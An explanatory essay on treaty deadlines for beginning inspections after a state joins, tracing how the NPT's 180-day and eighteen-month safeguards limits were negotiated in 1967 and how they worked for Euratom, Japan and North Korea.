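# Deadlines for starting inspections after a state joins an arms control treaty

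## What a verification deadline sets, and when its clock starts

Many arms control treaties let an international body or the other parties check whether a state is complying. These checks seldom begin on the day a state joins. Treaties set deadlines for a new party to declare what it has, conclude an agreement on inspections or let inspectors in, and the time between joining and such a deadline is the grace period. Diplomats set one of the best-known grace periods in the 1960s, when they wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. People who draft international agreements on artificial intelligence now have to choose similar deadlines.

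Three organisations do most of the inspecting under the nuclear and chemical treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has its own inspectors for civil nuclear material in the European Union and is a party to safeguards agreements alongside its member states.

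### From signature to routine inspection

A government usually starts by signing the treaty. If the treaty also requires ratification, signing does not bind the state to its terms, but it does oblige the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*. The government then seeks approval at home, often from a parliament, and passes any laws the treaty makes necessary. After that, the state deposits its instrument of ratification with the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's papers. A state that never signed can instead deposit an instrument of accession, which has the same legal effect.

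Entry into force, the date on which the treaty becomes binding, can come after a state has consented to the treaty. In between, the state does not yet have to carry out its obligations, and it may change its mind. Arms Control Law's *Palestine’s withdrawal of its instrument of accession to the CWC (Part 2)* examines one such reversal, under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The few earlier withdrawals seem to have come before the treaty in question was in force for anyone.

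Verification itself starts with the initial declaration, the state's first account of the weapons, materials or facilities that the treaty covers. An inspection agreement sets out where inspectors may go, what they may measure and how much notice they must give. In a baseline inspection, inspectors compare the declaration with what is on the ground. In later routine inspections, they look mainly for changes from that baseline. The order of these steps varies. The declaration comes early under the chemical convention, 30 days after the convention takes effect for the state. Under the NPT, the inspection agreement must come first because it contains the duty to declare.

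*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972) is the IAEA's model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements, under which the agency checks all nuclear material in a state without nuclear weapons. An agreement takes effect when the state notifies the agency in writing that it has met its own constitutional requirements. If the notice arrives on 3 March, the state must draw up an inventory of its nuclear material as of 31 March and send it within 30 days, by 30 April. Inspectors may make "ad hoc" inspections, which include the baseline check, on at least a week's notice. Meanwhile, the two sides write Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed technical rules for each facility, and must make every effort to have them in force within 90 days of the agreement taking effect. These rules name the "strategic points" in each plant, and routine inspectors have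 access only to those points and the plant's records.

### Four things a deadline can fix

A treaty can attach a date to any of these steps, and "the deadline for inspections" may therefore mean quite different things.

| What the date fixes | What the state must do | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Opening talks | Begin negotiating with the inspectorate | An agreed text |
| An agreement in force | Finish the talks and complete approval at home | A declaration, and working rules for each site |
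| A declaration | Send in its own account of what it has | Any check of that account |
| Admitting inspectors | Give access to the places the agreement covers | Knowledge of places the state left out |

The NPT sets deadlines for only the first two rows of the table. Under the clause, as published in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Text of the Treaty*, founding parties have 180 days to open talks, and every party has eighteen months from the start of talks to bring an agreement into force. The clause sets no date for inspectors to arrive.

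A state that meets one deadline may still miss the next, because the later steps depend on other bodies' decisions. A government can open talks by itself, but it needs the inspectorate's consent to conclude an agreement and may need its parliament's to bring it into force. The working rules can take longer still. Britain, which as a nuclear-weapon state accepted safeguards voluntarily, concluded an agreement with Euratom and the IAEA in 1976, and it entered into force in August 1978. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979) shows that the Commission was still seeking approval for the detailed arrangements the following year.

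An agreement can also be in force with hardly any verification under it. The IAEA introduced the "small quantities protocol" in the 1970s to spare states with little or no nuclear material most of the detailed procedures. Liou explains in *Legally bound*, a 2022 IAEA article, that under the original version the agency could neither receive declarations from these states nor carry out verification on their territory. The IAEA's governing board revised the protocol in 2005 to restore both. Some states kept the old text, and they would still count as having met the NPT's deadline, although the IAEA (2025) reports that it can no longer draw any safeguards conclusion about them.

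The last row of the table also has a gap. By visiting every declared site, inspectors can establish that a declaration is correct, meaning that the listed items are there in the stated amounts, but establishing that it is complete is harder. According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), the agency's board affirmed in 1992 that comprehensive agreements also cover undeclared material, but those agreements provide limited tools for finding it. These limits led in 1997 to the model Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives the agency more information and wider access.

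### General clocks and per-state clocks

A deadline also needs a starting event. A general clock starts when the treaty enters into force for its founding parties, so they all face the same date. A per-state clock starts when a state deposits its instrument, or when the treaty takes effect for that state.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect for its founding members on 29 April 1997. The US State Department's *Article XXI Entry into Force* reproduces the formula that set this date: 180 days after the 65th ratification, and no earlier than two years after the convention opened for signature. For a state that joins later, the convention takes effect on the 30th day after the state deposits its instrument of ratification or accession, according to the OPCW's *States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention as at 16 June 2018* (2018). Under Article III, as published by the University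 of Oslo, the time limit for a state's declaration runs from the convention's entry into force "for it", so the founders all had the same due date. A state that deposits on 1 June comes under the convention on 1 July and owes its declaration 30 days later, by 31 July.

States that join the NPT late have less time to open talks. A state that joined during the founders' 180-day window had only the days left in it, and a state that joins after the window must open talks by the day of deposit.

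There are decent reasons for such a difference. A regime's founders may have to wait for an inspectorate to hire staff and for someone to write a standard agreement. The NPT took effect in 1970, but the IAEA's board approved its model agreement only in 1971, as Liou recounts. A later joiner can start from the finished text. It can also choose its deposit date and prepare beforehand, whereas a founder's start date depends partly on how fast other countries ratify. Existing parties are already under inspection and may object if a newcomer enjoys the treaty's benefits for a long time without being inspected.

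These reasons do not apply to every state that joins late. Some join late because their administrations are small and overstretched, and a state that joins during a crisis has had no quiet years to prepare. A treaty cannot sensibly rely on a general clock alone, because a state that joined ten years after that clock started would be in breach on its first day, or would argue that no deadline applied to it.

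### What follows a missed date

The NPT sets an eighteen-month deadline for bringing a safeguards agreement into force, but attaches no automatic consequence to missing it. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Equatorial Guinea* profile for 2024 lists the country as a party since 1984, with a safeguards agreement that was approved in 1986 but had still not entered into force.

A missed date may instead lead to a report to a governing body. Under the IAEA model agreement, a state may object to individual inspectors, but if repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's Director General can refer the matter to its 35-state Board of Governors. The Board can call on the state to take essential and urgent steps without delay. If it finds that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, it can report the case further, ultimately to the UN Security Council. These powers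 come from the safeguards agreement, so they do not apply to a state that has failed to bring one into force.

A state may also lose benefits. Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the conference of its members to restrict or suspend the rights of a party that fails to correct a compliance problem in the time set. Nuclear benefits serve partly as an inducement. The US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* presents technical partnerships as something a state gains by joining the NPT and bringing a safeguards agreement into force. The pressure this creates depends on how much the state wants those benefits.

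The remaining possibility is a default rule, under which the treaty or agreement itself fixes what happens when a deadline passes. The IAEA's model agreement has two modest ones. First, the agency and the state should if possible settle within 30 days which inspectors may carry out the first visits, and if they cannot, inspectors do the work temporarily. Second, until the Subsidiary Arrangements name the strategic points, inspectors may go to any location where the initial report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material. A state that drags out the talks therefore faces broader access in the meantime than it would under the finished rules. The Additional Protocol has a similar clause, which the IAEA guidance quotes, allowing the agency to apply the protocol's measures while any necessary arrangements are pending.

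Default rules seem to be the strongest of these devices because they remove much of what a state could gain by stalling. But they settle only a legal question, and an inspector with a clear right of entry still needs a visa and someone to let them into the site. Both of the IAEA's examples also apply under an agreement that the state has already accepted.

### The case for a grace period and the case against

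The argument for allowing time is that a new party has a lot to set up. The IAEA guidance lists laws to control nuclear material, an independent authority with legal powers to oversee it, a national accounting system and a channel for communicating with the agency. Plant operators have to measure their material, keep records and take a physical inventory. Under an Additional Protocol the work involves more ministries, because an education ministry may oversee relevant university research while another regulates uranium mines. A declaration prepared before any of this exists is likely to contain mistakes, and inspectors who later find a discrepancy will have trouble telling an honest mistake from a hidden stock.

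A state also needs time to prepare to protect its secrets. The IAEA's model agreement lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors can examine it without taking it away. A state can also ask for a special accounting boundary around a commercially sensitive process step, so that inspectors measure only what goes in and comes out. Someone has to identify these places and work out the procedures before the visit. Otherwise, the state will have to choose between exposing the secret and turning the inspectors away.

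But a grace period also lets a party to the treaty work unobserved. It could finish a project, move equipment or tidy up its records before anyone establishes a baseline. The closer a material is to use in a bomb, the sooner the IAEA aims to detect that some is missing. According to the US Department of Energy, its goals are one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials once irradiated, and twelve months for low-enriched uranium. By that measure, a uniform one-year grace period would be very long for a country with separated plutonium but probably harmless for one with no nuclear facilities.

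It is less clear how much cheating a shorter period would prevent. A state that intends to cheat can hide its activities before it joins, when no deadline applies. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons programme before it joined the NPT in 1991, so inspectors had to examine a programme that had already ended. An early safeguards agreement does not guarantee discovery either. Iraq's had been in force for nearly two decades when the IAEA uncovered its covert weapons programme in 1991. Still, concealment during a grace period has one advantage over concealment before joining, because the state can cite its membership as evidence of good faith. Other governments may then relax export controls or become less suspicious.

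States can also do much of the preparation before deposit. According to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, the interval between signature and ratification is there for states to obtain domestic approval and pass legislation. That weakens the claim that they need the same time again afterwards, though less so for a state that accedes without having signed, or for work that needs the inspectorate's participation, such as the rules for a particular plant. A treaty can set an early date for the declaration and first visit and a later one for the detailed arrangements. States can also agree to provisional application, which means acting on some or all of a treaty's duties before it formally enters into force. Inspections could then begin while the parliament is still debating, provided that the government already has the power under its own law to let the inspectors in.

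## How the Non-Proliferation Treaty got its 180 days and 18 months, 1965–1968

The NPT's two time limits, 180 days to open talks with the IAEA and eighteen months to bring an agreement into force, come from the bargaining of 1967. By then the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in principle that states without nuclear weapons should accept inspection, but they disagreed about who should inspect Western Europe. Euratom, whose members were then Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany, already had its own inspectors. The idea of a time limit began as a way to give the five members without nuclear weapons time to move to some form of IAEA inspection.

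### A three-year transition

In August 1965 the United States put a draft treaty before the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating forum in Geneva that American and Soviet diplomats chaired together. The draft set no deadline for inspections and committed parties only to "cooperate in facilitating" safeguards by the IAEA or an equivalent body. George Bunn, who negotiated for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, calls this provision tentative and vague in his *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006). The Soviet draft of the following month left out safeguards, according to *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) by Roland Timerbaev, who negotiated opposite Bunn as a member of the Soviet delegation.

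The two governments exchanged texts on compulsory inspection in November 1966, still without dates. In early March 1967, Adrian Fisher, the arms control agency's deputy director, attached a safeguards article with a definite period to his *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* to Secretary of State Dean Rusk. The article would apply IAEA safeguards as soon as practicable and no later than three years after the treaty entered into force. The same transition would cover every undertaking in the article, including the promise not to export nuclear material to countries without safeguards. Fisher expected this to help win over West Germany.

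There was also a practical argument for waiting. In March the Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, objected to the phrase "as soon as practicable" and asked for safeguards without delay. William Foster, the head of the American agency, answered that the IAEA had only twelve inspectors and might need two or three years to get the system fully running. By the American count, fifty countries then had nuclear reactors. The exchange is in the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), a formerly secret official history based largely on telegrams of the time. Foster's rough estimate is the closest thing in the record to a calculation behind the three years, but Fisher had written that figure into his draft about two weeks earlier.

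### The automatic clause and its removal

On 31 March 1967 the United States sent its main allies a longer version. Euratom's inspectors could keep working if the IAEA verified the results under procedures acceptable to both organisations. They would have three years from the treaty's entry into force to agree on those procedures. If they failed, the IAEA's own safeguards would apply. Diplomats called this default rule the "guillotine".

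Ambassador Grewe, West Germany's representative at NATO, complained on 4 April that the three-year deadline would weaken Euratom's position in its talks with the IAEA. If the talks failed, the IAEA would get full inspection rights anyway, so any government that wanted those rights could gain by letting them fail. The Soviet Union had a seat on the IAEA's Board of Governors and wanted that outcome. American officials replied that the Euratom countries had seats on the Board too and could protect their own interests there. They also thought some limit was necessary because, without one, the talks could reach an impasse and other countries would put off their own inspections until Europe had settled its arrangements.

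The Americans kept the time limit but gave up the automatic clause. West Germany proposed a sentence requiring Euratom and the IAEA to reach agreement within three years, without specifying what would happen if they did not. The United States accepted it in April, and the other Euratom countries soon did the same, according to the U.S. Department of State's history. When Foster gave Roshchin the revised draft on 25 April, Roshchin criticised it for not stating explicitly that IAEA safeguards would apply after the three years. Foster replied that it was the best the United States could do, given Euratom's opposition to the Soviet text.

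In May, West German diplomats wanted the treaty's review conference to take up the question if three years passed without agreement. The draft that the Americans and Soviets completed in June set that conference for five years after entry into force, so a failed negotiation could have waited two more years for review. In July the Belgians circulated a text with no time limit. They expected the Euratom states to withhold ratification until they had a satisfactory agreement, and a deadline could not bind states that had not yet joined.

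| Proposal in 1967 | Time allowed | If there was no agreement by then |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 31 March | Three years from entry into force | IAEA safeguards would apply |
| West Germany, April | Three years from entry into force | Not stated |
| West Germany, May | Three years from entry into force | The review conference would take up the question |
| Belgium, July | No limit | Not stated |
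| Roshchin's text, 1 September | 180 days to open talks, then eighteen months | Not stated |

### Roshchin's compromise of 1 September 1967

On 24 August the two superpowers presented identical draft treaties with the safeguards article left blank. Within days, Soviet delegates told Bunn and his colleague Culver Gleysteen that three years was too long, because Soviet guidelines allowed only a year and a half. The next volume of the official history (U.S. Department of State, 2018) reproduces the text that Roshchin handed to Foster on 1 September. The fourth paragraph of that text already contained the treaty's 180 days, its eighteen months and its separate rule for late joiners.

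The 18 months matched the Soviet guideline, and the 180 days before them brought the whole transition to about two years. Foster recommended the text to Washington as the best compromise available. He pointed out that the Euratom states could start negotiating immediately and could hold back ratification if the talks became difficult.

The compromise may not really have been Roshchin's. Bunn recalls that he, Timerbaev and two colleagues worked out a safeguards article together, although neither side had authority to depart from its instructions. Each delegation then reported the draft to its own capital as the other delegation's work. Timerbaev tells much the same story, with a "Roshchin plan" going to Washington and a "Foster plan" to Moscow. This may explain why the official history, which follows the telegrams, presents the text as a Soviet offer. Neither man identifies who put in the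 numbers, but Roshchin defended them firmly. He told Fisher on 22 September that the Soviet side had produced the fourth paragraph with great difficulty and that any attempt to change it would cause serious trouble.

### Whether a "guillotine" remained

Foster assured Washington on 1 September that the new text had no "guillotine". When NATO's council discussed it on 13 September, the Italian ambassador, Alessandrini, disagreed. He believed that IAEA safeguards would apply automatically if the two years allowed by the text passed without an agreement. He also objected to getting only two years when Italy had suggested five.

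Both readings had some support in the text. The fourth paragraph had no rule for failed negotiations, which supports Foster. But in the first paragraph each state without nuclear weapons undertook to accept IAEA safeguards, and that sentence did not mention an agreement. One could therefore argue that the duty would apply in full as soon as the time for negotiating ran out.

The allies were still divided on 26 September. British analysts thought the earlier American draft had contained a "guillotine" and the Soviet text did not. The West German representative cared less about the time limit than about the obligation to introduce IAEA safeguards, which the Soviet text plainly imposed. This was perhaps the more basic objection, since a longer deadline would only have postponed the obligation. On 5 October the United States told its allies that the IAEA could not apply safeguards in the Euratom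 countries until it had reached an agreement with Euratom.

That assurance did not satisfy Euratom. Later in October, its five members without nuclear weapons adopted common principles, one of which ruled out a "guillotine" clause. Their experts cited a time period as an example of a provision that might harm Euratom's position in the talks. A West German draft from the same weeks removed every specific period, but by the end of the month Foreign Minister Willy Brandt had agreed to keep them.

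On 2 November Fisher gave Roshchin an American revision that kept the numbers but changed the first paragraph. Each state would now accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement to be negotiated and concluded with the IAEA". Fisher explained that the IAEA always made an agreement with a country before inspecting it, and that the agreement was the controlling document. Roshchin called the new wording evasive, because nobody could tell what kind of safeguards the later talks would produce.

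The final treaty kept the wording, which largely settles the argument about the "guillotine". A state that misses the deadline breaches its duty to conclude an agreement, but the IAEA has no safeguards to apply until an agreement exists. Foster's reading fits the treaty that states signed, although Alessandrini's argument was reasonable given the draft he had.

### How much time Euratom would have

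The American delegation in Geneva thought that the choice between two years and three mattered less than it seemed. In mid-September 1967 it pointed out that the two years would start only when the treaty entered into force, probably a year and a half later. Euratom could begin exploratory talks with the IAEA at any time, so it would have more than three years to conclude an agreement. The delegation was still willing to ask for three years if the allies wanted that. By 5 October, according to the U.S. Department of State's history, the United States had decided not to seek the longer period and was telling the allies that Euratom would have substantially more than two years.

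The delegation's estimate was too low. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2016). The deadline for a founding party's agreement was therefore 1 March 1972, almost four and a half years after the delegation made its calculation.

The British representative at NATO suggested preliminary discussions with the IAEA before the treaty entered into force. Walter Stoessel, a State Department official, proposed a memorandum of understanding between Euratom and the IAEA before anyone signed the treaty. The arms control agency accepted that ratifications would probably have to wait for Euratom, but it opposed Stoessel's plan because it feared that most other states would delay signing until the memorandum was ready.

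### The Latin American precedent

On 22 September, Roshchin refused to lengthen the two-year period. He told Fisher that it came from the Treaty of Tlatelolco and so had some international standing. That treaty, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, had opened for signature in February 1967.

Article 13 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco contains both numbers and applies them to the same two steps as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each party must open talks with the IAEA on a safeguards agreement within 180 days of depositing its ratification, and the agreement must enter into force within 18 months of the start of talks.

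The record nearly proves that the NPT's negotiators copied these periods from the Latin American treaty. Roshchin's remark is direct evidence, although he was defending a bargaining position and mentioned only the two-year total. Bunn lists the treaty's safeguards language among the materials he used for his draft. Timerbaev mentions the treaty only as his delegation's precedent for letting several states make an agreement with the IAEA together, which allowed Euratom to take part without being named in the NPT. He writes nothing about the periods except that the deadline fell from three years to eighteen months. But both delegations were working with the Latin American treaty's safeguards provisions, and it is very unlikely that they arrived at the same pair of periods independently.

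None of these accounts explains why the Latin American negotiators chose 180 days and eighteen months. The numbers do not seem to be based on any estimate of how long it takes to set up inspections. Foster had given a rough estimate of two or three years in March, but the September discussion was mainly about how long Euratom would need to negotiate.

The NPT also differs from Article 13 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco in two ways. Under Article 13, the 180 days run separately for each state from its own deposit, so a country that joins late gets as much time to open talks as one that joined early, whereas the NPT's 180 days ran only once, from the treaty's entry into force. Article 13 also makes an exception for unforeseen circumstances and force majeure (events outside a state's control). The NPT has no such exception, which makes it stricter on paper.

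### Article III.4, clause by clause

The first of the paragraph's four sentences requires states without nuclear weapons to conclude agreements with the IAEA, individually or together with other states. Under Roshchin's text of 1 September, they "may" do so. Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko gave Rusk a revised version on 25 September that changed "may" to "shall", and the American draft of 2 November kept the change. Allowing states to act together meant that a single agreement could cover the Euratom countries.

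The 180 days in the second sentence ran from 5 March to 1 September 1970, so the founding parties had to begin negotiating before the IAEA had its model agreement.

The third sentence requires states that join after the 180 days to begin talks by the day they deposit their instruments. The drafts of September and November 1967 mentioned only instruments of ratification. The final treaty adds accession, so the rule also covers a country that joins without having signed.

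Under the fourth sentence, the eighteen months run from the start of talks, so the final date depends partly on what the state does.

| State becomes a party | Talks begin | Agreement due in force |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March 1970 | The same day | 5 September 1971 |
| 5 March 1970 | 1 September 1970, the last permitted day | 1 March 1972 |
| 1 August 1970 | 1 September 1970, the last permitted day | 1 March 1972 |
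| 1 June 1975 | The same day | 1 December 1976 |

A founding party that waited until the last of the 180 days to open talks had almost two years to finish, while a state that joins after that period has eighteen months. The rule also gave founders a slight incentive to delay, because one that opened talks on the first day had to finish about six months earlier than one that waited until the last.

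Oddly, the wording also gives a late joiner less time after joining if it starts negotiations early. Suppose that a government opens formal talks on 1 June 1974 and deposits its instrument on 1 June 1975. Counted strictly from the start of negotiations, its 18 months end on 1 December 1975, six months after it joins. If it had waited until deposit to open talks, it would have had until 1 December 1976. The treaty does not define when negotiations begin, so a government can presumably avoid this by calling its early contacts exploratory, the word that the American delegation used for Euratom's.

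### What the clause leaves out

Article III.4 has no rule for what happens if a safeguards agreement is not concluded by the deadline. The negotiators considered two, automatic IAEA safeguards and referral to the review conference, but adopted neither. IAEA safeguards would have applied automatically under the American draft of March 1967 if negotiations stalled. Under the final text, the state remains without an agreement for as long as the talks last, so a government that does not want inspectors can benefit from delay.

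The paragraph also sets no penalty. Another part of Article III creates some pressure, because it bars parties from supplying nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless the required safeguards cover it. In March 1967 American officials had told Italy that a breach of the safeguards requirements might lead other parties to withhold nuclear supplies. This could matter a great deal to a country with reactors to fuel, and the Euratom states were concerned enough to insist that existing supply commitments continue while they negotiated. Fisher's draft of early March would have given the supply rule the same three-year transition as everything else, but the time limits in the final article apply only to the safeguards agreements. The supply rule puts little pressure on a state that imports no nuclear material or can produce its own.

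Article III also does not provide for interim inspections or a provisional declaration while a state waits for its agreement. The negotiators may have accepted this more easily because the countries they were arguing about were already under inspection. Euratom's inspectors worked in Western Europe, and the United States had the right to inspect the research reactors it supplied abroad. But these arrangements did not cover every plant in every country that might join, and a state that had built its facilities without foreign help might have had no inspectors at all during the wait.

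Finally, a state cannot meet the eighteen-month deadline without the IAEA's consent. The Euratom countries saw this as protection and later delayed ratifying until they had acceptable terms. For a state that has already joined, the need for consent makes it hard to tell from a missed deadline alone whether the government negotiated in good faith and ran into real disagreements or raised objections to keep inspectors out.

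## The nuclear deadline in practice: Euratom, Japan and North Korea, 1970–1993

The NPT's eighteen-month deadline applies only to bringing a safeguards agreement into force. The deadlines for later steps are in the IAEA's 1971 model agreement (document INFCIRC/153).

### The clocks inside the agreement

The model has separate timing rules for paperwork, plant drawings and visits. The paragraph numbers are those of the IAEA text.

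| Paragraph | Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | The state sends its initial declaration, which the text calls an initial report | 30 days from the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force |
| 85 | The two sides settle who may carry out the first inspections | 30 days from entry into force, if possible |
| 40 | The Subsidiary Arrangements take effect | 90 days from entry into force, or later if both sides agree |
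| 42 | The state supplies design information on existing plants | During the talks on the Subsidiary Arrangements |
| 42 | The state supplies design information on new plants | As early as possible before nuclear material goes in |
| 71 and 83 | Inspectors come to check the initial declaration | At least one week after the IAEA gives notice |

Only the declaration has a firm date, and talks on the Subsidiary Arrangements often ran late. In 1990, almost two decades after the model appeared, a conference of NPT parties drafted appeals to states to finish negotiating their Subsidiary Arrangements and to make it easier for inspectors to get visas. The conference failed to adopt a final declaration, but the IAEA circulated the draft as *Fourth NPT Review Conference* (1990) at the request of 23 delegations.

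Design information covers a plant's location, capacity and layout, the path of nuclear material through it and the operator's accounting procedures. The IAEA uses this information to decide where to measure, and under paragraph 48 it may send inspectors to check the building against it. If the talks on an existing plant go slowly, the design information also comes late. The rule for new plants is even looser, because the deadline depends on when nuclear material arrives, and the exact limit is left to the Subsidiary Arrangements. A state could half-build a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, before it had to tell the IAEA.

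Suppose a state accedes on 12 December 1985, opens talks the same day and meets every later deadline at the last moment. Its agreement enters into force on 12 June 1987. On 30 July it sends its declaration, describing its nuclear material as of 30 June. If the IAEA gives notice on the day the declaration is sent, the first inspectors arrive on 6 August 1987, and the Subsidiary Arrangements follow by 10 September. The inspectors arrive almost twenty months after accession, but the agreement's own deadlines account for less than eight weeks of that time. A founding party that used all its time would have received its first inspector on 7 May 1972, 26 months after the treaty entered into force.

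The eighteen months are a maximum, so a willing government can go much faster. It can also skip a stage by choosing, as the IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement* allows, to have its agreement take effect on signature. This suits a government that can bind itself without a parliamentary vote.

### Euratom and Japan settle their terms first

As Foster and the Belgians had foreseen in 1967, the five Euratom members without nuclear weapons signed the NPT but did not ratify it while Euratom negotiated with the IAEA. They signed in 1968 and 1969, with West Germany last. The parties signed a safeguards agreement in April 1973. All five governments deposited their instruments of ratification on the same day in May 1975, five years after the treaty entered into force.

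Japan also delayed ratification. It signed the treaty a month before it entered into force, but wanted safeguards terms no less favourable than Euratom's. It had settled the substance of those terms with the IAEA by early 1975, ratified the treaty in 1976 and signed its safeguards agreement nine months later.

| | NPT signed | Instrument deposited | Safeguards agreement signed | Eighteen months from deposit | Agreement in force |
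|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, West Germany | August 1968 to November 1969 | 2 May 1975 | 5 April 1973 | 2 November 1976 | 21 February 1977 |
| Japan | 3 February 1970 | 8 June 1976 | 4 March 1977 | 8 December 1977 | 2 December 1977 |
| North Korea | Acceded without signing | 12 December 1985 | 30 January 1992 | 12 June 1987 | 10 April 1992 |

If the eighteen months are counted from deposit, Japan finished with six days to spare and the Euratom states were sixteen weeks late, even though they had signed their agreement two years before they ratified the treaty. On the stricter count, from the start of talks, the Euratom states' time had run out before they joined. Waiting to ratify therefore did not quite keep them within the letter of Article III.4, but it did remove the danger that had worried them in 1967, that the deadline would force them to accept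 the IAEA's terms.

Paragraphs 7 and 31 of the model gave the Euratom governments much of what they wanted. Under them, the agency must verify the findings of a state's own accounting system, make full use of that system and avoid duplicating its work. This came close to giving Euratom's inspectors the role the governments had sought for them. The detailed rules still took a long time to write. In 1979 the European Commission cited "lengthy and difficult" discussions with the IAEA as its reason for using a different text in the agreement for Britain.

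If the deadline runs from the day a state deposits its ratification, a careful government can bargain beforehand, when no deadline applies and other countries are eager for it to join. IAEA safeguards took effect in the Euratom countries almost seven years after the NPT entered into force, although the negotiators in 1967 had argued for months over whether to allow two years or three.

The delay probably did little harm in these cases. Euratom's inspectors were at work throughout, and Japan relied on imported nuclear equipment and fuel that came with inspection rights. Joining late with the terms settled also has some advantages over joining early and then falling into breach. But a country with no earlier inspections could use the same freedom to avoid inspection for as long as it liked.

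### North Korea joins first and negotiates later

North Korea did things in the opposite order. It joined the IAEA in 1974 and in 1977 accepted an older kind of safeguards agreement that covered only two facilities: a small research reactor from the Soviet Union and a critical assembly, a low-power arrangement of fuel for experiments. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), North Korea began building a larger reactor of its own in 1979 at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang. This reactor, which the 1977 agreement did not cover, was to produce 5 megawatts of electricity. It ran on natural uranium, and its fuel was well suited to making plutonium for weapons.

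An American satellite photographed the foundations in 1980, and the United States later asked Moscow to press North Korea to join the NPT. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997), an extract from the agency's official history, repeats the common report that the Soviet Union made accession a condition for supplying power reactors. North Korea acceded on 12 December 1985 but never received the reactors. The Soviet offer had been a reason to join the treaty, and once it lapsed, North Korea had little to gain by concluding a safeguards agreement.

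Joel Wit, Daniel Poneman and Robert Gallucci, three former American officials who worked on North Korea, put part of the blame for the missed deadline on the IAEA in *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite* (Brookings, 2004), the opening chapter of their history. They write that the agency sent Pyongyang the wrong form of agreement, and that nobody noticed until the North Koreans rejected it as an infringement of their sovereignty, when the eighteen months were nearly over. The agency then sent the right form, but another eighteen months passed without an agreement.

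The mistake is plausible, and it points to a weakness in the clause, which set no deadlines between the start of talks and the final date. No one therefore had an occasion to ask what the two sides were negotiating about. But neither Fischer nor the account of the dispute that the IAEA sent to its members in 1993 mentions the error.

The further claim that the IAEA formally gave North Korea more time is less well supported. History News Network's *The History of the 1994 Agreed Framework* (2006) says the agency extended the deadline by eighteen months "without objection". The NPT gives the IAEA no power to do this, and Fischer counts from the original date when he calls the agreement nearly five years overdue. More likely, the agency and the main governments tolerated a second eighteen-month period. Even that would have ended in December 1988, more than three years before North Korea's agreement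 entered into force.

### The reasons Pyongyang gave

North Korea wanted political conditions met before it would conclude an agreement. Its main argument concerned the nuclear weapons that the United States kept in South Korea. The two allies also held a large military exercise every year, Team Spirit, which North Korea regarded as a rehearsal for invasion.

Other governments replied that the treaty allowed no conditions. The Earl of Caithness, a British minister, told the House of Lords in February 1991 that the eighteen-month obligation was "unqualified" (Hansard, 1991), the same word used in the draft from the 1990 conference. In talking points of May 1991, the US State Department (1991) opposed linking the safeguards agreement to American security arrangements in South Korea, because the duty to conclude the agreement followed directly from joining the NPT.

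This was legally correct, because Article III.4 has no exception for a state that feels threatened. The political argument was harder to dismiss, and the United States accepted part of it. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons worldwide. In December the South Korean president declared that there were no nuclear weapons in his country, and North Korea announced that it would sign its safeguards agreement once the United States confirmed this. In January 1992 South Korea cancelled that year's Team Spirit exercise, and a senior American official met a North Korean party secretary in New York. North Korea finally signed the IAEA's *Agreement of 30 January 1992* (1992) on that date.

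Some American officials had been wary of such a bargain. At a meeting in July 1991, Reginald Bartholomew, an under secretary of state, argued that if the United States started rewarding countries for keeping promises they had already made, it would never be able to stop. He was willing to offer something for a ban on reprocessing, which the NPT did not require, and North and South Korea agreed to that ban in December. Yet the United States had also promised the high-level meeting specifically in return for North Korea's signature on the safeguards agreement, as Brookings recounts. North Korea had sought such contact for years, so the meeting was a modest reward for signing in 1992 an agreement that had been due since 1987.

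The IAEA's *Communication Dated 20 April 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994) reproduces a memorandum from North Korea's foreign ministry, which says the country's assembly approved the safeguards agreement on 9 April 1992 on the premise that no NPT depositary would deploy nuclear weapons in Korea or threaten the North with them. The United States was one of the depositaries, and by 1994 the ministry was citing American military exercises as evidence that this premise had failed and that the agreement was in effect suspended. The IAEA's position was that the agreement remained in force.

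### What the IAEA and other governments could do

The IAEA had few means of its own to press North Korea, because the 1977 agreement did not cover the new reactor. The agency could send drafts and explain the procedures. The physicist David Albright describes a delegation that went to North Korea in 1991 partly to teach officials how safeguards worked. The Board criticised North Korea. It could also cut off technical assistance, but did so only in June 1994, during a later stage of the dispute.

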